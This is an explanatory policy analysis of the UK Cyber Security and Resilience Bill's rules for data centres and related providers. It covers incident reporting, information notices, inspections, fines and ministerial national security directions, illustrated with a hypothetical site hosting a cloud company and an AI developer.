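In 2024, techUK argued that data centres needed no new regulator. The policy paper responds to this kind of argument with evidence of harm. The government estimates that outages cost the industry "low single-digit billions" a year, and puts customers' lost productivity in 2019 at £0.7 billion. These figures support some regulation, but they do not show that 1 MW is the right threshold. The government also argues that 28% of UK businesses and 62% of large ones rely on data centre services, but these figures too describe the whole sector and do not distinguish a 2 MW site from a 40 MW one.

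Several peers thought the Bill had too many regulators. Clement-Jones and Lord Birt separately proposed replacing them with a single Office for Cyber Resilience, according to UK Parliament's list of 21 August. This would help a cloud company that owns its building, because one regulator would oversee both sets of duties. It would also require a large reorganisation just as the new duties began, and risk losing staff who understand particular sectors. Clement-Jones's version would have required ministers to report to Parliament on how the new body would keep that expertise.

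Clement-Jones also wanted companies that meet recognised security standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001, to be presumed to have complied with the corresponding duties. Regulators could have overturned the presumption in individual cases. This would have saved certified companies from proving the same thing twice. It would have been less useful for physical failures, because an information security certificate is poor evidence that a data centre's cooling will keep working in a heatwave.

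Managed service providers were concerned instead that the definition might include businesses posing little risk. Another of Clement-Jones's amendments would have excluded consultants, software support and help desks that have no administrative control over customers' systems. Kidron, by contrast, wanted to let regulators bring in small companies whose services posed a disproportionate risk. Under her proposal, the AI Security Institute could also have done this for digital services. Headcount is a poor guide to risk in AI because a small team can run a widely used system on rented chips.

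Ministers have resisted naming specific threats in the Bill's duties. When an MP proposed listing fraud as a risk that digital service providers must manage, the minister replied that this was unnecessary because the duty already covered all hazards, including physical ones. The minister added that later rules and guidance would provide the detail.

### What needs secondary legislation

The government will bring the data centre provisions into force through secondary legislation, according to the policy paper. From that point, operators above the threshold would automatically have the basic duty to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, and would have three months to register.

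When first registering with Ofcom, an operator would have to give its name, its registered or principal office, its directors' names and its contact details. It would then have to report any change within seven days. It would not have to give the location or capacity of its data centres, the names of its tenants or whether any of them runs AI. Ministers could require such information through secondary legislation, and Ofcom could also ask individual operators for it.

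Ministers still have to set out the factors that make an incident significant enough to report. Until they make the promised rules on critical suppliers' duties, designating a supplier would have little effect on its day-to-day security. The government's October amendment on AI-related cyber incidents will also need secondary legislation and consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

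The government also intends to adjust the scope as technology, the market and the risks change. If more AI developers built private clusters of 8 or 9 MW, ministers could lower the enterprise threshold. Until ministers lowered it, Ofcom would have to justify designating each site individually, and it might struggle to show that a cluster used only for training is essential to anyone but its owner.

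## Incident reports, information notices and inspections

Ofcom would learn from registration who runs a data centre, but very little about what happens inside it. For that, it would rely on incident reports, written demands for information and inspections, with fines for companies that failed to cooperate. The clauses and fines below are from the first version of the Bill, which UK Parliament published in November 2025. Both Houses have since amended the Bill, so some details may have changed.

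### The duty to manage risk

The process begins with the operator's duty to take appropriate and proportionate security measures, which applies whether or not anything has gone wrong. Clause 19 requires each regulator to publish guidance on these measures, which the Bill does not list, and to keep the guidance consistent with any code of practice that ministers issue. For the colocation company at the invented site, the guidance might cover who can log in to the cooling controls remotely, or how often staff must test the back-up generators.

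The existing regulations require operators of essential services to prevent incidents, limit the damage from any that occur, and achieve a level of security appropriate to the risk, "having regard to the state of the art". That phrase means a company cannot rely indefinitely on measures that were adequate when it bought them. The Bill gives managed service providers much the same duty.

A regulator can fine a company for neglecting these duties even if no attacker has exploited a resulting weakness. The reporting and inspection powers matter because the regulator must first find out about the weakness.

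### What counts as a data centre incident

Under the existing NIS Regulations, an incident is an event with an "actual" adverse effect on the security of network and information systems. Clause 15 of the Bill extends the definition to events "capable of having" an adverse effect, and to effects on the systems' operation as well as their security.

A data centre operator must report an incident if it could have had, has had, is having or is likely to have any of these effects:

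- a significant impact on the operation or security of the systems the operator relies on to provide the data centre service in the UK
- a significant impact on the continuity of that service
- any other significant impact in the UK or part of it

The words "could have had" cover near misses. Suppose somebody steals an engineer's password for the cooling controls at the 40 MW site, but a second login check keeps the thief out. With access, the thief could have shut down the cooling for the whole building, so the colocation company would probably have to report the attempt even though it did no harm.

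An electricity company might not have to report the same event. For other essential services, an incident must have actually affected the systems, and its impact must be significant or likely to become so. The Bill lists factors for judging significance for these services, such as the number of users affected and how long the incident lasts, but clause 15 contains no such list for data centres.

In August 2026 Baroness Neville-Jones proposed two amendments to narrow the definitions, according to UK Parliament's list of 14 August. The first would have replaced "capable of having" with "likely to have" in the general definition of an incident. The second would have removed "could have had" from the definition of a data centre incident. She said the first change would match the likelihood tests the Bill applies to reporting elsewhere.

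Narrowing the definition has a good practical argument behind it. Almost any fraudulent email could have led to a serious break-in if an employee had opened it, and a regulator that received a report of every one would struggle to find the important ones. But an attacker who fails at one data centre may try the same method at the next, and a report of the first attempt would let officials warn other operators. The amendments would also have made less difference to serious cases than they appear to. An intruder who takes control of the cooling system has already had a significant impact on its security, even without changing any settings, so the operator would have to report the break-in under either wording.

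Theft of model weights is harder to classify. A thief could copy the AI developer's model from the cloud company's servers without touching the colocation company's systems or interrupting its service. Only the last effect on the list might apply, "any other impact" that is significant in the UK. A stolen model that criminals could use against British banks might meet that test. But an operator only has to report incidents it is aware of, and the colocation company would be unlikely to notice files leaving a tenant's server.

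The cloud company is more likely to notice. Its reporting test takes into account whether the incident has compromised the confidentiality of data "relating to users" of its service, which could well include a customer's model. The government proposed widening this to any data relating to the service, according to UK Parliament's list of 26 August. Both versions require a significant impact in the UK, and the cloud company could argue that the theft of an American developer's model mainly harms a US business.

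### The 24-hour and 72-hour reports

Suppose the colocation company becomes aware of a data centre incident at 9 a.m. on a Monday. It must send an initial notification by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, giving its name, the service concerned and brief details of the incident. A full notification is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, because both deadlines run from when the company first became aware.

The full notification must cover when the incident occurred, how long it lasted, whether it is continuing, what kind of incident it was and what impact it has had or could have had, including abroad. If an incident at another regulated company caused it, the operator must identify that company. The operator has to provide this information only "so far as known", so it can report on time before finishing its investigation.

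The deadlines leave some doubt about when a company becomes aware of an incident. A monitoring system might raise an alarm at 2 a.m. that nobody reads until 9 a.m., or staff might see a fault at once but take a day to realise that an attacker caused it. The regulator's guidance must cover the reporting duties and could settle when awareness begins in such cases.

The Bill makes the Secretary of State and Ofcom joint regulators of data centres. An operator must send its reports to both and copy them to the NCSC at the same time. As a regulator, the department responsible for the Bill would receive these reports without having to ask Ofcom for them. In the November 2025 version of the Bill, only cloud companies and managed service providers report to the Information Commissioner, although Business Quarter describes all such reports as going there.

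The cloud company has the same two deadlines. If the cooling failed and its servers shut down, it would report to the Information Commission while the colocation company reported to Ofcom and the minister. The NCSC would receive both sets of reports and would be the first body able to see that they described the same event.

The original Bill required nothing after the 72-hour report. Baroness Harding of Winscombe proposed adding a final report within a month, setting out the likely cause and the company's response. A regulator could also have requested an intermediate report, due within 14 days at most. If the incident was continuing after a month, the company would have sent a progress report instead, followed by a final report within a month of the incident ending. For incidents at digital service providers, both the Information Commission and the AI Security Institute could have requested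 the intermediate report.

Three days is often too short to establish how an attacker got in, so a final report would probably be the most useful of the series. The regulator could get most of the same facts through an information notice, but it would have to ask each time, and the answers would be harder to compare across incidents.

### Telling customers

After sending the full report, a data centre operator must take reasonable steps to work out which of its customers in the UK the incident is likely to harm. It must then tell those customers what kind of incident it was and why it thinks they are likely to be harmed. Clause 16 requires it to do this "as soon as reasonably practicable", and to consider disruption to the service and any risk to the customer's data. Cloud companies and managed service providers have the same duty. According to Business Quarter, all three would also have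 to update customers as an incident develops, which the original clause did not require.

At the hypothetical site, the colocation company would notify the cloud company, which would then have to consider whether to notify its own customers. The AI developer might never receive a notice, because the duty covers only customers "in the United Kingdom". A US developer with no British office may not qualify, even though its model is on British servers. The developer, which owns the most valuable files in the building, would then depend on its contract to learn of the break-in.

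Harding also wanted companies to notify customers within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, and to advise them on how to protect themselves. The advice would be useful, since a customer who knows about a break-in can change passwords or move work elsewhere. But the deadline would have been awkward to apply, because the amendment kept the clause's opening words, under which the duty begins only after the company has sent its full report. To notify customers on time, a company would have had to finish that report within 24 hours instead of the 72 it was otherwise allowed.

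### Who else can see the information

A regulator or the NCSC may tell the public about a data centre incident if this is necessary to manage it or prevent another, or is otherwise in the public interest. The regulator may also order the company to do so. Officials must consult the company first and may not release anything that could damage a regulated company's security. They may release information that damages its commercial interests, such as that a preventable fault shut the site down.

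The rules are stricter when officials warn other regulated companies about an incident. Those warnings cannot contain confidential information or anything that might harm a regulated company's security or commercial interests. The Secretary of State, Ofcom and the NCSC could therefore tell other data centre operators how an attacker got in, but probably not which tenants' halls the attacker reached.

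Clause 18 allows much wider sharing within government. Regulators can share what they obtain with each other, the Secretary of State, law enforcement bodies, the NCSC and other UK public authorities. The permitted purposes include cyber regulation, national security and the detection or prosecution of crime. A regulator may share only information that is "relevant and proportionate" to the purpose.

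A separate provision lets regulators give the Secretary of State information that may help assess the availability of data centre services in the UK or make national security policy. This provision does not repeat the proportionality requirement. Information a regulator collected to check a company's security could therefore also help ministers estimate how much computing capacity the country has.

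These provisions appear to cover both the AI Security Institute and the Investment Security Unit, although they name neither. The Institute could receive a report about an attack on an AI model if national security required it. Officials considering the state fund's offer for the colocation company could see the company's record of incidents, and might learn that it was already struggling to control who entered its data halls.

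Clause 18 overrides duties of confidence, so a company cannot prevent this sharing by marking a document confidential. It does not override the main prohibitions in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs the interception of communications. A body that receives information can pass it on only for the permitted purposes, or with the consent of both the source and any business it identifies.

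The original Bill let a regulator share information with a public body in any country if the body's work appeared to correspond to that of a British cyber regulator or the NCSC, or to concern national security or crime. In October 2026 the government moved to restrict international sharing to the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper. That covers 35 foreign countries: the 30 in the EEA (the EU's 27 members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland, and the UK's four Five Eyes partners (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

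The restriction would reassure companies that feared their reports might reach a hostile government. It would make little difference to the two American companies at the invented site, because US authorities could still receive information about them. If the state fund came from a country outside the 35, British regulators could not use these powers to tell its government about the colocation company's weaknesses, although the fund might still learn of them as a shareholder.

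### Information notices

Under the 2024 designation, a company could refuse a request for its tenant list. Clause 20 of the Bill would require the company to provide the list if the regulator "reasonably requires" it for work under the regulations. The regulator makes the demand in an information notice, which must describe the information, explain why the regulator wants it, set a deadline and warn of the consequences of failing to comply.

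A regulator can send a notice to anyone who appears likely to have the information, including unregulated companies and people outside the UK, wherever they store it. The Secretary of State and Ofcom could therefore question the AI developer directly about the invented site, even if the Bill imposes no other duty on it. For example, they could ask how many of the site's chips it rents, or which of the colocation company's staff have been inside the developer's area.

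A regulator can also publish a notice addressed to a whole category of unregulated companies, and the Bill specifically permits using notices to establish whether someone meets the conditions for regulation. Ofcom and the minister could use this power to find private AI clusters close to the 10 MW threshold for enterprise data centres. For example, they could require every company running its own cluster above 5 MW to state the site's rated IT load.

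The regulator can require companies to "obtain or generate" information they do not have, or to collect and keep records they otherwise would not. It could tell the colocation company to keep hourly power readings for each hall for a year, on the grounds that they show whether the cooling can cope with the load. The same readings might reveal when a tenant was running its chips hard for weeks, as a developer does when training a large model.

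The clause exempts only communications protected by legal professional privilege, such as a company's exchanges with its lawyers about its legal position. It does not exempt trade secrets. The main limit on a request is therefore its purpose. A regulator can reasonably ask for a customer list to find out which hospitals depend on a site, but it would struggle to justify requesting one to study the AI market.

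### Inspections

Regulation 16 of the NIS Regulations lets inspectors enter premises, copy or remove documents and equipment, interview people and carry out tests. The Bill would apply this regulation to data centre operators by making them operators of essential services, and Schedule 1 of the Bill would extend it to managed service providers.

The Bill adds some safeguards. Before an inspection, the inspector must give the company a notice explaining the possible consequences of not cooperating. Nobody has to "produce, or provide an inspector with access to, a privileged communication". Inspectors cannot use their powers on "premises, material, equipment or individuals" outside the UK, but they can demand documents and information stored abroad. A British inspector could demand the cloud company's security logs from a server in Virginia but could not go there to examine the server.

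At the hypothetical site, an inspector could walk through the plant rooms, question the engineers, copy the door logs and test whether the generators start when the mains supply fails. At the cloud company, the inspector could usefully test whether one customer on its machines can reach another customer's files.

The inspection powers in regulation 16, as amended by the original Bill, cover operators of essential services, digital service providers and managed service providers. They do not cover critical suppliers or unregulated companies, though both can receive information notices. The Information Commission could inspect the AI developer if the developer's own service counted as cloud computing. Otherwise regulators could send it questions but could not use regulation 16 to inspect its offices or interview its staff.

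Clause 31 allows ministers to create broader powers later through secondary legislation. They could authorise inspectors to search premises and to seize and keep documents, information "or other things". The rules could also apply to critical suppliers, including their servers. Ministers can decide whether inspectors must obtain a warrant first.

### Tenants' servers and model weights

The Bill does not say whether an inspector can take a tenant's server or whether a regulator can demand a copy of a model, but its wording leaves room for both. It refers to "equipment" without limiting the term to what the regulated company owns, and a server is plainly equipment. Model weights are information in the ordinary sense, and nothing in the clause on information notices excludes them.

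We can only infer whether a regulator could lawfully use the powers in this way. The regulations are meant to keep certain services secure and running, and an inspector visits the colocation company to check how well it does that. Its cooling controls, door locks and network are directly relevant. The inspector might also need to examine a tenant's server if an attacker had used it to get into the cooling controls. Removing a rack of AI chips to find out what model was running on them would have nothing to do with the colocation company's duties.

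The cloud company could also dispute the inspector's right to enter the halls it leases, arguing that they are its own premises rather than the colocation company's. The lease may give the colocation company, as landlord, only a limited right to enter. A regulator could avoid this dispute by having the Information Commission inspect the cloud company at the same time.

An inspector has a stronger case for examining the servers when inspecting the cloud company, because the company relies on them to provide its service. If thieves had broken in, the inspector might reasonably copy a storage drive to trace what they had done. The drive might contain the model weights, though encryption could prevent the inspector from reading them. The inspector would have obtained the weights only as a by-product of investigating the break-in.

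A direct demand for the weights would be much harder to justify. Access logs and encryption records would show who logged in, when a file was copied and how well the company guarded it, and the company could hand over those records without giving anybody the model. The weights show none of this, and a copy held by the regulator would be one more that thieves could steal.

A company facing such a demand could also invoke the Human Rights Act 1998, which protects property as well as privacy. The first version of the Bill carries a statement by Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, that its provisions are compatible with the rights in that Act. A court would probably ask whether the regulator could have achieved its purpose with a less intrusive request, and in most cases involving model weights it probably could have.

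The same reasoning applies to tests of a model's abilities. A regulator can require a company to generate information, which in principle might include evaluating a dangerous model. But the regulator would learn little about the security of the cloud service that hosts the model from a test of whether it can help somebody design a weapon. A test of whether outsiders could use the model to break into the cloud company's systems would be easier to justify.

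### Enforcement notices

A regulator can serve an enforcement notice on a company if it has reasonable grounds to believe the company has broken its duties. The notice can require the company to take particular steps, which under the Bill can include steps outside the UK. A US cloud company that manages its British servers from Seattle could therefore have to change how its staff there log in.

The regulator can also issue an enforcement notice to anyone who ignores an information notice, including a company that the regulations do not otherwise cover. The company must comply with the enforcement notice even if it has already paid a fine for the same failure. If it still refuses, the regulator can take it to court.

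### The maximum fines

Before fining a company, the regulator must serve a notice of intention and consider any response. The fine must be appropriate and proportionate. The regulator must take account of the harm the failure caused, what the company did to put it right and whether the company has broken the rules before.

Clause 21 sets two maximum penalties. The standard maximum is £10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. It applies mainly to administrative failures, such as not registering or not sending the NCSC its copy of an incident report. The higher maximum is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. It applies to poor security, failing to report an incident, failing to notify customers, obstructing an inspection and ignoring an information notice.

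Clause 32 would let ministers set an even higher limit in new security rules under Part 3 of the Bill, up to the greater of £17 million and 10% of worldwide turnover. The table applies all three limits to the companies at the invented site.

| Company | Turnover | Standard maximum | Higher maximum | Limit for future rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation company | £500 million | £10 million | £20 million | £50 million |
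| Cloud company | £50 billion | £1 billion | £2 billion | £5 billion |
| AI developer | £20 billion | £400 million | £800 million | £2 billion |

If the AI developer is outside the regulations, it has no duty to register, manage risks or report incidents, yet it could in theory face a fine of up to £800 million for refusing to answer an information notice. The limit on fines under future rules would apply to it only if those rules covered it.

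Actual fines would probably be far lower, because a regulator would have to show that the amount was proportionate. It would struggle to defend fining the cloud company £2 billion for filing a report a day late if the delay harmed nobody. The link to turnover still matters for a company of that size, because a fixed limit of £17 million would be about three hours' revenue.

The original text appears to have a gap. A regulator can fine a company for disobeying an enforcement notice, but the lists of offences to which the two maximum fines apply do not include that failure. The regulator could get round this by fining the company for the failure that led to the notice.

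Baroness Morgan of Cotes proposed fining senior executives as well, according to UK Parliament's list of 14 August. Her proposal would have let a regulator penalise a chief executive or director who had agreed to the company's failure, knowingly allowed it or caused it through neglect. Personal fines might get a board's attention when the company can easily afford its own fine. But they could also make executives reluctant to put doubts about security in writing, which would make later investigations harder.

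### Appeals

Under the Bill, a company could appeal against an enforcement notice, a fine or its designation as a critical supplier. The appeal would go to the First-tier Tribunal, an independent body that hears challenges to many kinds of official decision. An unregulated company could also appeal if it received an enforcement notice or a fine for ignoring a request for information.

The Bill's list of appeals does not include information notices. If the AI developer thought a request for its model weights was unlawful, it could refuse, wait for the regulator to serve an enforcement notice and appeal against that, but it would risk a fine. It could instead ask a court for judicial review of the request, in which a judge would decide whether the regulator had acted within its powers.

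### Enforcement in practice

It is unclear how often regulators have inspected or fined companies under the existing NIS Regulations, so the maximum fines are a poor guide to what a data centre operator should expect. A regulator with few inspectors may rely on companies' own accounts of their security, whatever its legal powers. In November 2026, the Lords' National Resilience Committee urged ministers to make sure that regulators had "sufficient resources and capacity to enforce requirements effectively", as Martin reported.

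Clause 17 of the Bill would let regulators fund more enforcement by charging the companies they regulate, either through a regular fee or by invoicing a particular company for work on it. A regular fee need not reflect the work done on the company that pays it, so a well-run data centre could help pay for the investigation of a badly run one. Regulators would have to consult some of the companies before setting the fees, and publish what they collected and what the work cost.

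Those statements would show spending rather than results. Each regulator would also have to report the number and nature of incidents once a year, but this duty would not cover inspections, enforcement notices or fines. The Secretary of State would have to report on how the legislation was working at least every five years, which is a long interval for an industry that expects to triple its capacity by 2030. Lord Clement-Jones proposed shortening it to three years.

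## National security directions

Fines and inspections enforce industry-wide duties, but Part 4 of the Bill would let a minister order a particular company to take a specific action, such as searching its network for an intruder within a week. *Power to direct regulated entities*, a UK government policy paper, explains the need for this power with an American example. In February 2024 the United States said that hackers backed by the Chinese state had got into the networks of its water, energy and transport infrastructure, possibly to prepare for later attacks. If that happened in Britain today, ministers could advise the affected companies but could not order them to act.

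Part 4 starts at clause 43 in both the first version of the Bill and the version peers examined in September 2026. In August the government tabled amendments that would extend the Part to high-risk suppliers without changing the maximum penalties.

### The test for a direction

Under clause 43, a minister can give a company a direction only if the minister considers that both of these conditions are true:

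- A "security or operational compromise" of a relevant computer system, or the threat of one, creates a risk to national security.
- The direction is necessary and proportionate in the interests of national security.

The first condition is broad. According to the *Memorandum from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), which explained the Bill's powers to a Lords committee, a compromise includes unauthorised access and can affect a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A relevant system is one that a company uses or relies on for an essential activity, or for a supply whose absence would risk disrupting that activity.

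A minister could act on a risk to national security that does not concern the essential service itself. For example, spies might copy model weights from the cloud company's servers while every customer's service kept running.

The policy paper says the power is for "imminent or live threats", but the clause does not require a threat to be imminent. The paper also says a minister would normally consider alternatives and the economic impact. The Bill doesn't list these factors, though a court would probably expect a minister to have considered them before calling an order proportionate.

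Under the original Bill, only regulated companies can receive a direction. At the invented site, that means the colocation company and almost certainly the cloud company, but probably not the AI developer.

### What a direction can require

A direction tells a company "to do, or not to do, a particular thing". Clause 43 gives examples of what that might be. The company might have to:

- manage its systems in a particular way
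- reduce the risks to an essential activity, or to a supply on which that activity depends
- provide information, including about whether it has complied
- stop or limit its use of particular goods, services or facilities
- avoid installing particular goods, or taking up particular services or facilities
- remove, disable or modify goods or facilities, or modify services
- appoint a cyber security expert, whom the Bill calls a "skilled person", to help it comply

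Like an enforcement notice, a direction can also require a company to act outside the UK.

The list does not mention software. In February 2026 the Liberal Democrat MP David Chadwick proposed adding a requirement to "remove, disable or modify hardware, software or other facilities", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026), a record of the committee debate. The government kept the phrase "goods or facilities" in its August amendments. The list only gives examples, and the general power covers any "particular thing", which weakens any argument a company could make that a program or a file of model weights is neither goods nor a facility.

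A company needs the minister's written approval before it appoints a skilled person, and the minister can rely on a list that GCHQ publishes. Lord Holmes of Richmond wanted ministers to define the necessary expertise in regulations, according to UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026). Such a definition would help a company that already employs good specialists and does not want to pay for outside ones.

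### Consultation, secrecy and conflicting duties

Before giving a direction, the minister must consult the company and anyone else the minister considers appropriate, as far as is reasonably practicable. The direction must give reasons, a start date and a reasonable period for any action it requires. The minister need not consult or give reasons if doing so would be contrary to the interests of national security.

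The minister can also forbid the company to reveal what the direction contains, or that it exists. This prohibition must itself be necessary and proportionate. It can also bind anyone the minister consulted, so the cloud company might know about an order to the colocation company but be unable to warn its customers. If an employee leaks the information, the employer is responsible unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent the leak.

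Secrecy could conflict with a company's other duties. Suppose the intelligence agencies want to watch an intruder in the cooling controls for a fortnight before cutting off their access. The minister directs the colocation company to leave the access in place and tell nobody, but the Bill also requires the company to notify customers an incident is likely to harm. Clause 44 lets the minister resolve this by notifying the company that it cannot reasonably comply with both. The company is then excused from notifying customers, so far as that conflicts with the direction, until the minister withdraws the direction's requirement.

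Clause 44 covers regulatory duties under legislation. It does not mention contracts, so a company might still have to argue with a customer over whether obeying a direction excused a breach of contract.

### Monitoring and review

Under clause 45, a minister can monitor a company's compliance or pass the job to a regulator, as Narayan told MPs in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 45* (2026). The regulator would collect evidence of the company's compliance, or its preparations to comply, and report back. For data centres, this would normally be Ofcom's job. The Secretary of State is the other joint regulator, but the Bill does not allow a minister to be given a monitoring order.

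Clause 46 lets the minister demand information from "a person", which includes companies that the regulations do not cover. The policy paper mentions only regulated companies. The minister can demand only information reasonably required to use the powers in Part 4 or to decide whether to use them, so a demand could come before any direction. The AI developer might have to say which of its accounts an intruder had used, even if nobody could direct it to close them.

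Inspectors would have much the same powers as in a regulator's routine inspections, but could use them only to check compliance with a direction or with a later decision enforcing it. The company may have to pay the reasonable costs of the inspection. The original text allows these inspections only for regulated companies, but the August amendments would extend them to anyone who received a direction.

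The minister must review each direction "from time to time", and can vary or cancel it. The Bill sets no interval for reviews, so a direction could stay in force for years without one.

### Penalties

A minister who thinks a company has disobeyed a direction must first send it a notification setting out the alleged failure, the steps to put it right and the proposed fine. The company can respond. If the minister still believes the company disobeyed, the minister can issue a "confirmation decision", which orders the company to act and may impose the fine. The minister can then ask a court for an injunction, and a company that ignores the injunction may be in contempt of court.

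| Failure | Maximum fine | Maximum for each further day |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying a direction | £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | £100,000 |
| Refusing information or obstructing an inspection | £10 million | £50,000 |
| Breaking a secrecy requirement | £10 million | £50,000 |

The 10% limit needs secondary legislation on how to calculate turnover, and until that exists the maximum is £17 million. The government intends to make the regulations before it brings the power into force. It also intends regulators and ministers to presume that only the turnover of the company that received the direction counts, unless there are clear reasons to include the rest of its group. If the cloud company's British subsidiary received the direction and had a turnover of £300 million, the maximum would be £30 million, or £5 billion if the whole group's turnover counted.

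The daily fines would matter much less to a company of that size, which earns £100,000 in about a minute. An injunction would probably matter more.

In the original text, the £10 million limit on fines for refusing information also applies only to "a regulated person", although the minister can demand information from anybody. An unregulated AI developer that refused would apparently face no fixed maximum, only the rule that a fine must be appropriate and proportionate. A government amendment would delete the word "regulated" so that the same limit applies to everyone.

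### Directions to regulators

Clause 53 lets a minister direct a regulator on how to use its cyber security powers, generally or for a specific function. The minister must consider the direction necessary and proportionate in the interests of national security, but does not have to identify a compromised system or a threat to one.

The UK government's *Power to direct regulators* lists five regulators that a minister could direct: Ofcom, Ofgem, the Civil Aviation Authority, the Information Commission and the Drinking Water Quality Regulator for Scotland. The power excludes government departments and devolved governments that act as regulators. In the paper's example, a hostile state invades one of Britain's partners, the NCSC warns of a greater threat at home, and the minister directs regulators to update their guidance. The minister who presented the clause to MPs argued that a sudden change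 in technology or world affairs could leave whole sectors vulnerable, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 53*.

The regulator must obey a direction given to it, but Part 4 provides no fine if it doesn't. The Bill does not require the minister to consult the regulator first, though the policy paper says ministers "would be expected to engage" with it. The secrecy provisions for companies do not apply to directions given to the regulator.

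At the hypothetical site, a minister could direct the Information Commission to inspect the cloud company, or direct Ofcom to advise every data centre operator to restrict remote access to cooling controls. The direction would not change the regulator's powers, so if a minister told Ofcom to demand a copy of the model weights, Ofcom would still have to show that it reasonably required them for its own work.

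The power could nevertheless help ministers reach companies outside the regulations. For example, a minister might direct Ofcom to consider designating an AI developer whose private 8 MW cluster is below the enterprise threshold. Ofcom would still have to apply the legal test, but if it designated the developer, the minister could direct the developer too.

### The August amendments on suppliers

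Clause 43 deals with compromised systems and threats to them. Ministers also worry about equipment that nobody has yet misused, from suppliers that a hostile government might be able to influence. *Expert commentary what the Cyber Security Resilience Bill means for organisations today*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, says the government is concerned that such products could be used for espionage or destruction, or could have dangerous design flaws. It adds that the government would prefer to manage these risks through a voluntary scheme of guidance and collaboration.

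The amendments would add a power to give "vendor-related directions". Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*, wrote that these could result in a ban on buying from risky vendors. To give one, a minister would have to consider that a risk to national security "arises or could arise" from a company's use or potential use of another company's goods, services or facilities. The direction would have to be necessary in view of that risk, and its requirements would have to be proportionate. It could require the same kinds of action as a direction under clause 43, and would have to name the supplier and the product.

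Ministers would first make regulations naming the companies, or types of company, that could receive these directions. Both Houses would normally have to approve the regulations beforehand. In an urgent case, ministers could make them immediately, but they would lapse after 28 days, not counting longer parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approved them. Anything ministers had already done would remain valid, so a direction might stay in force after the regulations lapsed.

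A further amendment would let ministers create a mandatory referral scheme. Companies would have to submit certain purchases to the government, which would decide whether to give a direction. Ministers could define these purchases by value, type, supplier or importance to an essential service. The scheme would resemble the duty to notify under the NSI Act, but would apply to purchases from suppliers rather than acquisitions of companies. If ministers included AI chips, a cloud company might have to wait for a decision before ordering several thousand of them. Ministers could set a time limit for decisions, but could also let themselves pause or extend it.

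The same group of amendments would widen clause 43 to cover unregulated companies that carry on essential activities or provide essential goods or services. Ministers would again have to specify them in regulations. This is the most direct way Part 4 might reach the AI developer, though a minister would have to show that its model was essential to something. That would be hard to show for an experimental model that only the developer's own researchers used.

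The government also proposed letting the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster exercise every power in Part 4. The holder of this post is usually the senior minister in the Cabinet Office but is not a Secretary of State, so the original wording would have excluded them. Under the proposal, Nandy's department would no longer have to act alone, and a direction could come from the department now responsible for AI strategy and the AI Security Institute. Companies might reasonably want to know before an emergency which minister would be in charge.

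None of this would deal with the state fund's offer for the colocation company. The fund would not be a "vendor", because owning part of a company does not in itself mean supplying it. In June, MPs debated a proposal for a review of the risks from foreign state ownership of bodies connected with relevant computer systems, according to UK Parliament's record of the report stage. Ministers would have had to publish the review within six months of the Bill becoming law. The review might have identified a worrying shareholder, but ministers would still have needed the NSI Act to do anything about the shareholding.

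### The Huawei precedent

Ministers already have a similar power over telecoms companies. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets them designate a supplier on national security grounds and then direct telecoms operators to limit their use of its products. In October 2022 the government designated the Chinese manufacturer Huawei and gave directions to 35 operators.

The operators had to stop installing new Huawei equipment in their 5G networks immediately and remove what was already there by the end of 2027. They had until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei equipment from the network core, which handles the most sensitive functions. In full-fibre broadband, where it considered the risk lower, the government capped Huawei's share of the access network at 35%.

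Setting different deadlines for different parts of the network made the directions easier to justify as proportionate. A similar order to data centres might give them a few weeks to remove a supplier's equipment from their door locks, but several years to replace its chips. The telecoms Act has the same maximum penalty of 10% of turnover, but applies only to providers of public communications networks and services. Housing a phone company's servers does not make the colocation company such a provider.

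The Huawei case is a less helpful guide to emergencies. The government had announced the 2027 deadline in July 2020, more than two years before it gave the directions, and operators were already replacing equipment. It had consulted Huawei and the operators. Nobody has yet shown how well this kind of power works when a company has two days to comply, cannot discuss the order and disagrees with it.

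The August amendments would drop the telecoms procedure's requirement that a minister separately designate a supplier before directing its customers. The minister would have to consult the supplier unless national security prevented it. The government would also have to publish a notice of each direction, with a summary and reasons, but could leave out anything that would damage national security or do unreasonable commercial harm. A supplier might therefore lose its British customers without learning the full case against it.

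### Four directions at the invented site

The table shows the words in clause 43 that would help a minister justify four possible directions, and the words a company would use to resist them.

| Direction | Company to direct | Words in support | Words against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the cooling controls | Colocation company | "management of relevant network and information systems" | "necessary", if the company would do it anyway |
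| Remove a supplier's network switches | Whichever company owns the switches | "removing, disabling or modifying goods" | "compromise", if officials only distrust the supplier |
| Disconnect the AI developer | Cloud company | "modifying services" | "proportionate", or "compromise" if the only concern is the model |
| Hand over the model weights | AI developer, or the cloud company if it can read them | "provision of information" | "necessary", if less sensitive evidence would do |

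The order to patch is the easiest to defend. If GCHQ learned that a hostile state had found a flaw in the cooling software, a system the whole building depends on would be under threat. Most operators would install the update without a direction once officials explained the danger. A direction would be useful against an operator that kept delaying because the update meant shutting down part of the cooling. The minister would have to allow enough time to install it safely, since overheating the building would cause the disruption the order was meant to prevent.

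The minister's power to order the switches removed would depend on the evidence. If officials had found hidden remote access in them, clause 43 would clearly apply. If they knew only that a hostile government could put pressure on the manufacturer, the company could argue that this was not yet a threat to any particular system. The August wording, which requires only a risk that "could arise", would make the minister's case much stronger.

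The minister would also have to direct the right company. The colocation company may own the switches that connect its cameras and door locks, but the cloud company owns the ones that connect the AI chips. Removing these could stop thousands of chips from working together, so the cloud company would have a good argument for replacing the switches in stages.

Disconnecting the AI developer would be justifiable if an intruder had taken over its account and was using it to attack a hospital's systems on the same cloud. The cloud company could suspend only that account. Directing the colocation company to cut power to the hall would be much harder to justify as proportionate, because it might disconnect the hospital too.

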